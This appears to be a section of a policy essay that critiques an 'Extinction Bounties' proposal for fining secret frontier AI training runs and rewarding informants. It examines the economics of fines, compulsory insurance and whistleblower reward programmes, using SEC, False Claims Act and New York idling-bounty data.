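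In Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the fine determines how hard insurers and their clients work to prevent crimes, and the bounty determines how hard hunters work to catch criminals. Hanson starts his argument for a larger fine from free entry, meaning that anyone who sees a profit in hunting can take it up.

Suppose the bounty is $100,000 and hunters spend an average of $60,000 to win a conviction. The $40,000 profit attracts more hunters, who chase the same offenders and often duplicate one another's work. The average cost of a conviction climbs until it is close to $100,000 and the profit has gone. Society has then used up roughly the whole bounty on detection. A fine that covers the full cost of a crime has to cover this spending as well as the direct harm, so Hanson's rule becomes

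F = H / *p* + B.

The fine exceeds the bounty by H / *p*. Hanson thinks this gap should also be large compared with the fine, for example with a fine more than three times the bounty. If the gap were small, most of the damage from the crime would come from the cost of hunting criminals. Legalising the activity would then be tempting, unless that led many more people to take it up.

This reasoning is much weaker against a $1 million extinction bounty. The gap in Hanson's formula represents the harm, and Extinction Bounties abandons the attempt to charge for the harm. If the expected harm is $82 billion, hunters could spend the entire $1 million on every conviction and the waste would be trivial by comparison. Anyone who believed in the danger would also not want to legalise the work to save the money spent on hunting. The assumption of free entry also fits professional hunters better than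 an engineer who already has the records and would spend little to produce them.

Extinction Bounties hasn't settled on a payout share. Its *Compare and Contrast* lists a payout of "close to 100% of the fine" as an advantage over existing reward programmes, but an example elsewhere gives the hunter $10 million of a $50 million fine, or 20 per cent. The $40 million gap leaves room for a secret deal in which the offender pays the hunter not to report him. If the state keeps that money, it gains from having more offenders to fine, so Hanson would separate the officials who set the amounts from those who spend the revenue. A full payout removes the gap, but an offender could then get his own fine back by arranging to report himself.

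### When fines pay for enforcement

If bounty hunters are paid from fines, lawmakers also lose some control over how much enforcement there is. They can't save money as Becker suggested, by raising the fine and catching fewer people, because a higher fine attracts more hunters.

Landes and Posner derive this from the point at which competing hunters break even. For each offence committed, hunters collect *p* · F on average, and they keep entering the business until they spend that much:

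*p* · F = spending on detection per offence.

A higher fine therefore leads hunters to put more into detection, which raises *p*. This happens even if the fine deters so many offenders that total convictions fall, because hunters will spend more to catch each remaining offender. Lawmakers can cut the fine to discourage excess hunting, but this also weakens deterrence. Landes and Posner showed that, under their assumptions, even the best fine results in more enforcement than there would be under an ideal public system. They did not claim that actual police forces come close to that ideal.

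Over-enforcement matters little if the forbidden work is as dangerous as Extinction Bounties claims. At $82 billion of expected harm per offence, bounty hunters who cost society $10 billion a year would be worth the money if they prevented one offence every eight years. But if the risk is one in a billion, the expected harm is only $82 million, and the same spending would far exceed the harm it prevented. How much enforcement is worthwhile therefore depends on the disputed probability, even though that probability drops out of the formula for the fine. More enforcement also tends to produce more wrongful convictions, which are bad at any level of risk.

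A more serious objection is the opposite one, that private hunters will enforce the law too little. *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) found that this happens when an offence does enough harm. Hunters are paid from fines, so a law that deters almost everyone earns them almost nothing, and a bigger fine can't make up the difference once it already takes everything an offender owns. A police force can keep enforcing such a law because it can run at a loss.

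This example restates one from the paper in dollars. Suppose 1,000 people each own $1 million, the fine is $1 million, and their gains from breaking the law are spread evenly between nothing and $1 million. Each percentage point of *p*, the chance of conviction, costs hunters $2.5 million. At 75 per cent, the expected fine is $750,000, which deters 750 people. The other 250 offend, and hunters catch three-quarters of them, collecting $187.5 million and spending the same amount. At 90 per cent, only 100 people would offend, and hunters would collect $90 million but spend $225 million, so they stop at 75 per cent. For a sufficiently harmful offence, society would want to deter all 1,000.

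Polinsky proposes setting the bounty separately from the fine. In this example, a 90 per cent chance of conviction requires a bounty of $2.5 million, two and a half times the fine, and a 99 per cent chance requires $25 million. These payouts are far above the "close to 100%" of the fine that Extinction Bounties describes, and taxpayers or some other source would have to pay whatever the fine did not cover. Polinsky also warns that hunters who receive more than the fine have a reason to invent offences. The proposal also depends on competition between hunters. A single hunter would not want to deter the offences it profits from, and in this example no bounty would raise the chance of conviction above 50 per cent. Few outsiders have the skills to investigate a frontier AI company, so there might be little competition.

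The problem is smaller for insiders. Polinsky's result depends on the cost of keeping watch when nobody is offending, such as the wages of police officers on quiet streets. A professional bounty hunter who watches data centres has to cover that cost, and would go out of business after a few years without a conviction. An engineer at an AI company earns a salary during those years anyway, and would still notice a forbidden training run.

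## Who guarantees payment, and whether insurers could

An engineer who exposes a forbidden training run collects her reward only if the people convicted can pay it. Most of them couldn't pay $1 million, let alone $82 billion. People who owe more than their assets and insurance can cover are called judgment-proof, and their inability to pay weakens both the fine as a deterrent and the reward as an incentive.

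Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person who owns $30,000 and might cause an accident. A liability of $100,000 worries this person no more than one of $30,000, because either would take everything. People in this position take too little care and engage in dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for the harm. For example, a power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

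The same applies to a fine. If A is what the offender owns, the expected fine is

*p* · min(F, A),

where min(F, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. For someone with $300,000, raising the fine from $1 million to $82 billion changes nothing.

An offender's inability to pay also discourages bounty hunters. If proving a case against this person cost $400,000, a hunter would lose $100,000 even if conviction were certain, so nobody would take the case, whatever bounty the law promised. With fewer hunters, the chance of conviction, *p*, also falls.

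An insurer could fix both problems. It would pay the hunter even if the offender owned little, and it would charge the client in advance for the risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay only $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000.

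### What the insurer would do

Extinction Bounties illustrates the insurer's work with a story about farming. Dana Lee, a scientist, has a job offer from a start-up called Ecovault, but she needs personal liability insurance before she can enter the building. The underwriter, Marcus, wants a quarter of her salary and the power to shut down the company's fermenter remotely, because he has bought photographs and an invoice from a tipster that suggest Ecovault is cutting corners. Other insurers are just as wary, so new recruits can't get affordable cover and won't join, and Ecovault files for bankruptcy three months later.

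An insurer of AI engineers would start the same way, by finding out who employs an applicant and what the company is building. It would then set a premium and keep monitoring the client. The site suggests live data feeds, compulsory logs and audits, with discounts for clients who agree to them. This would help with adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. As careful engineers agree to share their logs, those who refuse are increasingly people with something to hide, and their premiums rise.

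The insurer's last step is to drop the client. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* says that dropping a client immediately shows bounty hunters where to look. But hunters would have to hear about it, and the insurer might not want them to. If the policy covers any offence committed while it was in force, an insurer that draws attention to a former client may end up paying that client's fine. If it covers only cases that reach court before it ends, the insurer can cancel as soon as it finds a violation, leaving the hunter with nobody who can pay. Lawmakers would need to require the first kind of policy and make insurers report cancellations to a public register. Even then, an insurer with damning evidence could keep the client and say nothing, or make a private deal.

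### What cover would cost

The premium for one year of full cover is

*p* · F + c,

where *p* is the chance that a court convicts the client for something done that year and c is the insurer's costs, including a return for its investors. The table leaves out the costs.

| Fine | Chance of conviction | Premium before costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
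| $82 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $82,000 |

The $10 policy is an example that Extinction Bounties gives alongside its littering story.

The $100 policy insures an engineer who does no covered work against a wrongful conviction. The price is low, but if a million engineers each faced that risk, courts would convict 100 innocent people a year. Anyone closer to forbidden work would pay much more. Marcus puts his firm's exposure at $4 million. If Lee earned $200,000, a premium of a quarter of that salary would be $50,000, which implies a risk of about 1.25 per cent on a $4 million exposure.

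Car insurers can estimate such risks from millions of past claims, but an insurer here would have no claims to work from, because nobody has ever been convicted of training a forbidden model. If it sells the $100 policy to 1,000 engineers and the true risk is one in 1,000, then each year it takes in $100,000 and pays out about $1 million on average.

The $82,000 premium is also misleading because it leaves out the cost of holding capital. With 10,000 clients, the insurer would collect $820 million a year and expect one conviction a century. But that conviction could come in the first year, so the insurer would need $82 billion ready from the start. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year for leaving their money at risk, each client's premium would rise by $410,000.

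### Whether anyone has the money

Insurers pass their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The broker Aon estimated that reinsurers worldwide had about $800 billion of capital at the end of June 2026, according to Global Reinsurance (2026). A single $82 billion fine would take about a tenth of that. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) gives a lower estimate of nearly $688 billion from another broker, Gallagher Re. Munich Re and Swiss Re, the two largest reinsurers, each collected about $43 billion in premiums in 2025, according to figures reproduced by the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation (2026), so the fine would use up nearly all of their combined premiums for that year.

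Reinsurers also need their capital for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover. They might survive one such fine, but ten would use up their capital. If courts caught one offender in ten, a single fine under Hanson's rule would be $820 billion, which would also use it up.

Insurers could cover a $1 million fine for one person, but the losses would tend to happen together. They can cover thousands of houses because most fires destroy only one. But the records used to convict one engineer of taking part in a forbidden run could also be used to convict everyone else who worked on it. A thousand people would together owe $1 billion, or $1 billion a day under the site's harshest version.

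AI companies can't currently buy nearly that much cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That amount would last about seven hours at $1 billion a day.

Insurers have mostly been trying to cover less AI risk. A standard clause that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions that year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests from large insurers, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. A few specialist insurers have started to offer AI cover, but usually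 for no more than $25 million to $50 million per client.

These policies cover harm caused by AI, not fines for building it. A fine is easier to insure in one respect, because the law sets the amount, whereas AI claims have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But CSIS also blames the retreat on insurers' inability to see which models their clients use and whether the promised safety controls exist. Insurers would find it even harder to detect a training run that a client was hiding because it was a crime.

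Other investors could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the extreme risks of frontier AI are too much for traditional insurance and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Global Reinsurance puts the market for catastrophe bonds and similar investments at $145 billion, so covering one $82 billion fine would take more than half of it.

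Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents or terrorism, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare similar support for catastrophic AI losses. Doing this for fines would be strange, since taxpayers would pay the penalty for someone else's crime. A government willing to spend that money could pay bounty hunters directly.

### Whether insurers would make good regulators

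Extinction Bounties calls insurers "the ultimate private regulators" and gives aviation as its main example. Underwriters refuse to cover airlines that don't meet strict standards for maintenance and training. Extinction Bounties cites a 1968 article by G. I. Whitehead Jr. to argue that underwriters also pressed the industry for better equipment, and gives them part of the credit for flight recorders, weather radar and reliable autopilots.

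Insurers do sometimes work this way. CSIS also lists aviation among the industries that insurers regulate, and notes that fire insurers founded the American body that writes model fire codes. But governments also license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The site does not separate the insurers' contribution from these other pressures.

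Aviation is also a poor guide because its insurers pay for crashes, while the insurer in an extinction bounty scheme would pay for convictions. It could save money by keeping its clients within the law, but also, just as effectively, by making them harder to catch. A reader on Overcoming Bias raised this objection to Hanson's plan, arguing that if hunters could force an insurer to hand over its records, the insurer would do better not to keep any. The reader added that companies already destroy old documents for this reason.

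Hanson replied that the fine would vary with how hard a client was to convict. That works if the fine is the harm divided by *p*, the chance of conviction, because halving *p* doubles the fine and the insurer gains nothing. A flat fine of $1 million wouldn't adjust in this way. The logs meant to earn clients a discount would also be some of the best evidence a hunter could find, so the law would have to require insurers to collect them and keep them for years.

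Insurance can also make the client less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. A $1 million fine with a 90 per cent chance of conviction would deter an uninsured engineer who stood to gain $500,000 from forbidden work, because the expected loss is $900,000. With a policy that pays 90 per cent of the fine, the expected loss falls to $90,000, and the work looks worthwhile. An insurer that knew about the plan would charge at least $810,000 for the policy, which would restore the deterrent, but an insurer that didn't know might charge $90.

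Shavell's later work reaches a similar conclusion about accidents. Compulsory insurance tends to make people safer when insurers can observe how careful their clients are. When insurers can't, it can make people more careless than they would be without insurance. Shavell finds that it may then be better to allow only people with enough assets of their own to take part in the activity.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers better support for insurers as regulators. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects cases on both sides. Some insurers have paid for safety research and enforced safety codes. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers then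 have less reason to punish the company. By that reasoning, insurers could do more good in frontier AI than in aviation.

But Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. The law would have to require catastrophe cover and encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains the advantage of size with the example of fire. One homeowner gets only part of the benefit of a fireproof house, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. Extinction Bounties instead relies on competition between insurers, which could lead them to attract customers with laxer scrutiny as well as lower prices. But AI companies that paid one another's fines through a mutual would all benefit if no member was ever caught.

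Trout would also bar companies from relying on captives, which are insurers they own. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this option. A captive would do little to guarantee payment of a fine, since the money would still come from a company the offender owns. Bounty hunters would also be unlikely to get tips from one.

### Insuring someone against the penalty for a crime

Even a willing insurer might not be allowed to pay. Many legal systems refuse to enforce insurance against criminal fines or the results of deliberate wrongdoing, because it would let people pay to avoid punishment. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, for example, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured person's wilful act. Training a frontier model is almost always deliberate, so an extinction bounty law would need an explicit exception for its own fines.

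Extinction Bounties answers that insurers would protect honest clients from accusations and rare accidents, but would not protect criminals from punishment. This is hard to reconcile with its littering story, in which an insurer offers to cover 90 per cent of the fine for a customer's first offence. Excluding deliberate violations would also defeat the purpose of the insurance, because a bounty hunter who caught a guilty engineer could collect only what the engineer owned.

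Hanson's version comes closer to solving this. In *Who Vouches For You?*, on Overcoming Bias, the offender has to pay the fine, and the insurer, or "voucher", pays only if the offender doesn't. Lawmakers could also let the insurer recover the money from the offender afterwards, so that the hunter would be paid in full and the offender could still lose everything. In some countries, insurers already compensate the victims of drunk drivers and then claim the money back from the drivers.

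An insurer allowed to recover its payouts from people found guilty could also pursue those convicted by mistake. Yet Extinction Bounties presents protection from false accusations as the reason ordinary engineers would want cover. Lawmakers could limit how much an insurer may recover, but this would bring back some of the moral hazard.

### Compulsory insurance or jail

Hanson would make everyone buy insurance. Extinction Bounties treats that as overkill for a law that most people will never come close to breaking. It leaves open whether all software engineers should have to buy insurance, finding no "knockdown arguments" either way. It says engineers and biologists would probably buy enough anyway, because they are conscientious and fairly well paid.

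Shavell's analysis suggests that voluntary insurance would tend to miss the people who most need a guarantor. If a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would go towards the $70,000 that they could not have paid anyway. For an engineer with $200,000 who faces a $1 million fine, the share is 80%. In Shavell's model, even people who dislike risk buy no insurance if their assets are too low.

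The site's fallback is jail for anyone who still can't pay after losing their savings and home. The threat of jail strengthens the deterrent for people with few assets and gives them more reason to buy insurance, but it doesn't pay the hunter. Extinction Bounties suggests that prisoners could work remotely to pay off the debt. An engineer who owed $1 million and had $300,000 would need 14 years to pay the rest at $50,000 a year. According to the site, hunters would still pursue such well-paid people. That is plausible for a founder with millions, but less so for an intern.

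Compulsory insurance is the better choice, but it would have to apply early. People who plan to train a model in secret won't buy a policy first, and requiring insurance for a licence would affect only those who apply for one. Lawmakers could instead require cover for technical staff at any company with more than a certain amount of computing power. A missing policy would be easy to prove, and a company without one would be breaking the law before it began any forbidden run. Small laboratories and universities might need help with the premiums, because compulsory insurance can shut out people whose work is worth the risk but who can't afford the cover.

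### Governments as offenders

Extinction Bounties also claims that an insurer's guarantee would stop "state actors" from avoiding payment through bankruptcy or sovereign immunity. The claim holds for bankruptcy if the insurer stays solvent, because the insurer still owes the bounty hunter after its client goes bankrupt.

Insurance doesn't get around sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally can't try another government or seize its property. A government with a secret AI project would have to buy a policy that rewarded people for exposing the project, and nobody could make it do so. Even if it bought one, the insurer would owe nothing until a court convicted the government, and immunity could prevent that conviction.

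Insurance can still put pressure on a state when other countries control something it needs. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most of the tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could no longer unload and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. Chip makers and data-centre owners could similarly refuse customers who had no insurance against extinction bounties, but this would not put pressure on a government that made its own chips and ran its own data centres.

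## Whether rewards would expose secret projects

A guaranteed reward works only if somebody reports the forbidden project. Extinction Bounties predicts that reports would come almost automatically, because a large project needs many people and any of them could claim the money.

Suppose n people know about a secret training run, and each of them will report it with probability *p*. (In the formulas for fines, *p* was the chance of conviction. Here it is one person's chance of reporting.) Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of them reports is

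1 − (1 − *p*)^n.

If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. At 3 per cent each, it is 95 per cent. The AI-drafted report on extinction bounties from April 2025 gives both figures correctly but misstates the formula as 1 − *p*^n, which is the chance that at least one person stays silent. For 100 people, that chance is almost 100 per cent.

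Extinction Bounties concludes that group projects are "virtually doomed to fail" under its scheme. It illustrates the pressure to inform with a story about a drug dealer who learns that the police will pay $100,000 for each conviction. He asks his two runners whether they would turn him in. One sounds loyal, but the other admits that $100,000 is a lot of money. The dealer decides not to wait, and the three of them hand over records on everyone they deal with, which lead to 17 convictions and $1.7 million in rewards. They also report themselves, which causes other problems.

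None of the three wanted to betray anybody, but each was afraid that somebody else would do it first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by informing, whatever the others do, even though they would all be safer if everyone kept quiet. The fear could make leaks more likely than the formula implies, because anyone who thinks a colleague might talk has a reason to talk sooner. The fear is strongest when only the first informant gets paid, as in the website's plan.

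### Teams that never leak

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues have a lot in common. A company planning a secret run would choose people it trusted, and they would probably share its view of the danger. They would also hear the same reassurances from the company's lawyers.

Suppose half of all secret teams never leak, and in the other half each member has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 per cent per person. With 100 people on each team, a team that can leak has an 87 per cent chance of producing a report and the others have none, so the overall chance is 43 per cent instead of the 63 per cent given by the original formula. With 1,000 people on each team, the original formula makes a report practically certain, but in the mixed case the chance can't exceed 50 per cent at any team size.

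The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how far a large project can depart from the formula. It employed more than 100,000 people, yet the American public learned what they had been making only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Most of the workers didn't know either, because they learned only what they needed for their own jobs. A few spies did leak secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI company could divide its work in the same way, so that many people worked on a forbidden run but only a few knew it was forbidden.

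The formula also leaves out time. If 1 per cent is each person's chance of reporting in a year and the training run takes four months, the chance that at least one of 100 people reports before it ends is about 28 per cent. A report also has to contain enough evidence to convict. If only one report in ten contained enough, the chance of getting a report that could secure a conviction from 100 people over a full year would be less than 10 per cent.

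### Smaller teams

If 20 people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a project, the chance that at least one of them would report it would be only 18 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each person would need a 45 per cent chance of reporting in a team of five, 14 per cent in a team of 20 and 3 per cent in a team of 100.

AI may make such small teams possible. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up the company's research by more than its public risk report had suggested. A company can use faster research to do more with the same staff, but one that wanted to hide a project would have a reason to use AI to keep the team small, since an AI agent can do an engineer's work and wouldn't be tempted to report the project for a $10 million reward.

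A smaller team also means a smaller reward if the informant collects a fine for each colleague. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the reward on the size of the training run instead of the number of people convicted.

A large training run still needs people to deliver chips, install them and repair the cooling, and these jobs are harder to hand over to AI. The workers may not know what the chips are for, but a professional bounty hunter could combine what they saw with other evidence. Extinction Bounties predicts that hunters would pay small sums for such information, so people could profit from what they know without bringing a case themselves.

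### After a ban

Training new AI models is legal and the leading companies announce the results, so no informant is needed to reveal it. Rewards for detection would matter only once a law prohibited some of this work.

A ban would also change who does the work. Today's laboratories employ people who worry a lot about extinction, and some of them speak out without a reward, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. After a ban, people like him would be among the least likely to join a secret project, and its managers would have good reason not to hire them. Those who did join would have accepted the risk of a ruinous fine, and perhaps prison, to build something illegal. Some would still turn their colleagues in for $10 million, but a survey of today's AI researchers would probably overestimate how many.

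The ban might prevent much dangerous AI development without any reports, because public companies might stop training larger models to stay within the law. Informant rewards are meant to expose developers who continue in secret, but there is the least evidence about those developers.

### Rewards from the SEC

Extinction Bounties supports its prediction by citing existing American reward programmes. The best known is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme, which Congress created after the financial crisis of 2008. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an informant qualifies for a reward by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC then pays the informant between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects.

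The SEC decides which cases to bring, and it adjusts the awards. In the 2025 fiscal year it cut eight awards because the informant had waited too long to report, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It can split an award between people who report together, whereas Extinction Bounties would pay only the first person to report. One informant who helped the staff understand complicated transactions received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the offender, a problem that a guarantee from an insurer is meant to prevent.

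National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives these figures for the last four fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The 2026 awards went to 65 people, or one for every 400 tips that year, though most awards are for tips from earlier years.

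Tips rose by 44 per cent over the period while enforcement actions fell by more than half. The commission's current leadership presents the fall as a deliberate choice. The figures show that an informant can do little if the agency doesn't want to act. This is an argument for letting bounty hunters take cases to court themselves, as Extinction Bounties proposes.

Two people also inflated the 2025 total of 27,000 tips by sending about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, tips still rose steeply, from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, and the increase may continue. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which they think could become compelling cases, though these lawyers have an interest in saying so. According to Schneier and Sanders, a single law practice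 won about a fifth of all the SEC's awards up to 2022.

One of Extinction Bounties' two main examples is the SEC's largest whistleblower award, nearly $279 million. The website says the recipient helped uncover bribery by the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. The SEC has never named the case. The link to Ericsson comes from a Wall Street Journal story based on anonymous sources (Insurance Journal, *Tipster On Ericsson Won SEC’s Largest Ever $279M Whistleblower Award*, 2023).

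More importantly, when the SEC (2023) announced the award, it said that the informant's information had widened the charges but had not prompted the investigation. The informant gave several interviews and written submissions, and the agency called this help critical. The award is therefore good evidence that insiders can strengthen a case against a company already under suspicion, but not that a large reward will reveal a project nobody knows about.

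Extinction Bounties also cites the almost $2 billion that the SEC had paid to nearly 400 insiders as proof that even the best-hidden conspiracies "reliably spring leaks". But the awards can't show how reliably conspiracies leak, because they leave out the ones that stayed secret.

### Lawsuits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the federal government, is closer to an extinction bounty because private people can bring cases under it. Congress passed it in 1863, when contractors were selling the Union Army sickly horses and artillery shells filled with sawdust. Kellerman's *The Case for Financial Crime Bounty Hunters* quotes Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the law, on the principle of "setting a rogue to catch a rogue".

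In a *qui tam* action, an informant sues on the government's behalf. The Department of Justice can take the case over, shut it down or let the informant continue alone. The offender pays triple damages plus penalties. The informant receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government joins, and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't (Engstrom 2014, *Whither Whistleblowing?*).

Informants filed a record 1,297 suits under the law in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. These and earlier suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year. But that total includes money the government may never receive, such as a $1.6 billion judgment that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary is appealing, as The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers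 at a Glance* points out. That may help explain why informants received only a little over $330 million, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases*, or about 6 per cent of the $5.3 billion, when the usual minimum is 15 per cent.

The proportions look more normal over a longer period. Kellerman calculates that since 1986, when Congress strengthened the law, the government has paid informants about $13.1 billion in today's money and obtained $76.6 billion. The US tax agency paid $1.6 billion between 2003 and 2024 for tips that recovered $9.8 billion. These programmes earn more than they pay out, but that matters less for an extinction bounty, which is meant to stop dangerous AI development, not raise money.

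Extinction Bounties' other main example is Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen. He alleged that Biogen had paid doctors to prescribe its multiple sclerosis drugs and disguised the payments as speaking and consulting fees. Biogen settled for $900 million without any court finding it liable. Bawduniak received $266.4 million, his lawyer told Reuters (Raymond, 2022, *Biogen finalizes $900 million drug kickback settlement, U.S. says*).

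The website calls this "not bad for a few years of saved documents", which leaves out the harder work of litigating the case. The government declined to join, so Bawduniak and his lawyers pursued it themselves for more than seven years. This supports the idea that private people will take on a powerful company when an agency won't, provided the reward is large enough to pay for that much work.

The dates are the most worrying part of the case for anyone who wants to apply the idea to AI. Bawduniak sued in April 2012, according to *Biogen agrees to pay $900 million in largest FCA Settlement Ever* (Siddiqui and Wasserstein, 2022), and Biogen settled in September 2022. The Department of Justice's *Biogen Inc. Agrees to Pay $900 Million to Settle Allegations* dates the alleged payments from January 2009 to March 2014. If the allegations were right, the payments continued for almost two years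 after he sued.

A court can still make a drug company repay the government ten years later, but a training run can finish in four months, and by then the dangerous model exists. Slow punishment may deter people who expect to be punished eventually, but it will have less effect on an engineer who thinks AI will have transformed or ended the world within ten years. This makes a power to pause suspicious runs before trial even more important.

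### Whether rewards cause more reports

Large awards don't prove that the money made a difference, since some informants would have come forward anyway. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) looked for such an effect in fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and informants can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

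That gap is large and fits the theory well. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody had detected. It also found that 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. A reward has to more than make up for such losses to leave an informant better off.

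Berger and Lee (2022) come closer to measuring deterrence in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* When the SEC programme began, some companies already faced lawsuits from informants under state laws, so the new rewards changed less for them. Berger and Lee compared these companies with others that had not faced such suits, and estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely in the second group.

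This is a good result for a securities regulator, but it would be disappointing for a law meant to prevent extinction, because roughly four-fifths of the offences would still happen. An extinction bounty might do better, since it would fine individuals as well as companies and pay informants a larger share. But nothing in the SEC's record supports the website's prediction that detection would quickly rise to 100 per cent.

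The evidence from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is more encouraging. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis tracked what happened to the kinds of billing that several successful lawsuits had challenged. The lawsuits produced $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimated that they saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging similar claims. However, he chose successful cases, and hospitals submit their bills to the agency they might be cheating, whereas a secret AI project would send no such records to anyone.

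Price-fixing is a better comparison in one respect, because the offenders have to trust one another. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni and colleagues, 2012) tested rewards in a laboratory experiment. Participants played competing firms that could secretly agree to keep prices high. Ordinary fines led to fewer cartels, but those that formed charged more, partly because members reported the cartel to the authorities to punish anyone who cheated on the agreement. When the experimenters paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

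This is the strongest support for the idea that rewards can destroy trust inside a conspiracy. But the participants played for small sums and could report a cartel without risking their careers or friendships. They also weren't committed to a cause. Someone who thinks AI will cure every disease, or that humanity ought to give way to it, may be harder to tempt than someone fixing prices for money.

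### New York's idling trucks

The real programme most like the littering story is in New York City, where people earn money by filming trucks and buses that leave their engines running. Most vehicles may not idle for more than three minutes. Penalties run from $350 to $2,000, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). A person who sends in a video receives 25 per cent of the fine if the city's environment department brings the case, or 50 per cent if they take it to the city's tribunal themselves. WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts* reports that the most successful participant had earned $895,737, which would take more than 10,000 fines at 25 per cent of the minimum penalty.

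The reward did not work by itself. New York's idling law dates from around the first Earth Day, in 1970, but went largely unenforced even though a bounty was technically available. That changed in the late 2010s, when the city began letting people submit videos online, according to Streetsblog NYC's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026). The department received 9,070 complaints in 2019, about 49,000 in 2022 and 124,000 in 2024.

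This is good evidence that outsiders will turn enforcement into a job if the offence is easy to see and prove. The department also upheld about 95 per cent of their claims. But a parked truck with its engine running is about as easy a target as possible, because the evidence is a few minutes of video filmed from a public street, and a forbidden training run can't be filmed that way.

It is harder to tell whether the programme has reduced idling. In the littering story, paid hunters clear the streets within months and then run out of offenders. But in New York, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026) reported 62,680 complaints by late May 2026 and expected a record year. Idling may still have fallen while more people filmed it, but complaint figures alone can't show whether it has.

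The fines may not deter much, partly because big companies can put off paying them. Amazon's delivery network ran up more than $9 million in unpaid fines before the city made a special effort to collect. Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024) cites a campaign group's finding that the city had scheduled tens of thousands of hearings more than 450 days after the complaint. Some companies then repeatedly postponed their hearings, according to a watchdog's report described by Meyer (2026) in *Watchdog*. If a three-minute offence recorded on video takes more than a year to reach a tribunal, a disputed claim about computing power could take much longer.

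The programme has also drawn opposition. In 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Nick Langworthy, proposed a bill that would stop New York from paying people for these reports. Gottheimer called the people who film the buses "bottom feeders". James Gennaro, a city councillor, wants to cut the payments and told reporters that "the days of the six-figure bounty hunters are over". The American Bus Association is challenging the programme in federal court.

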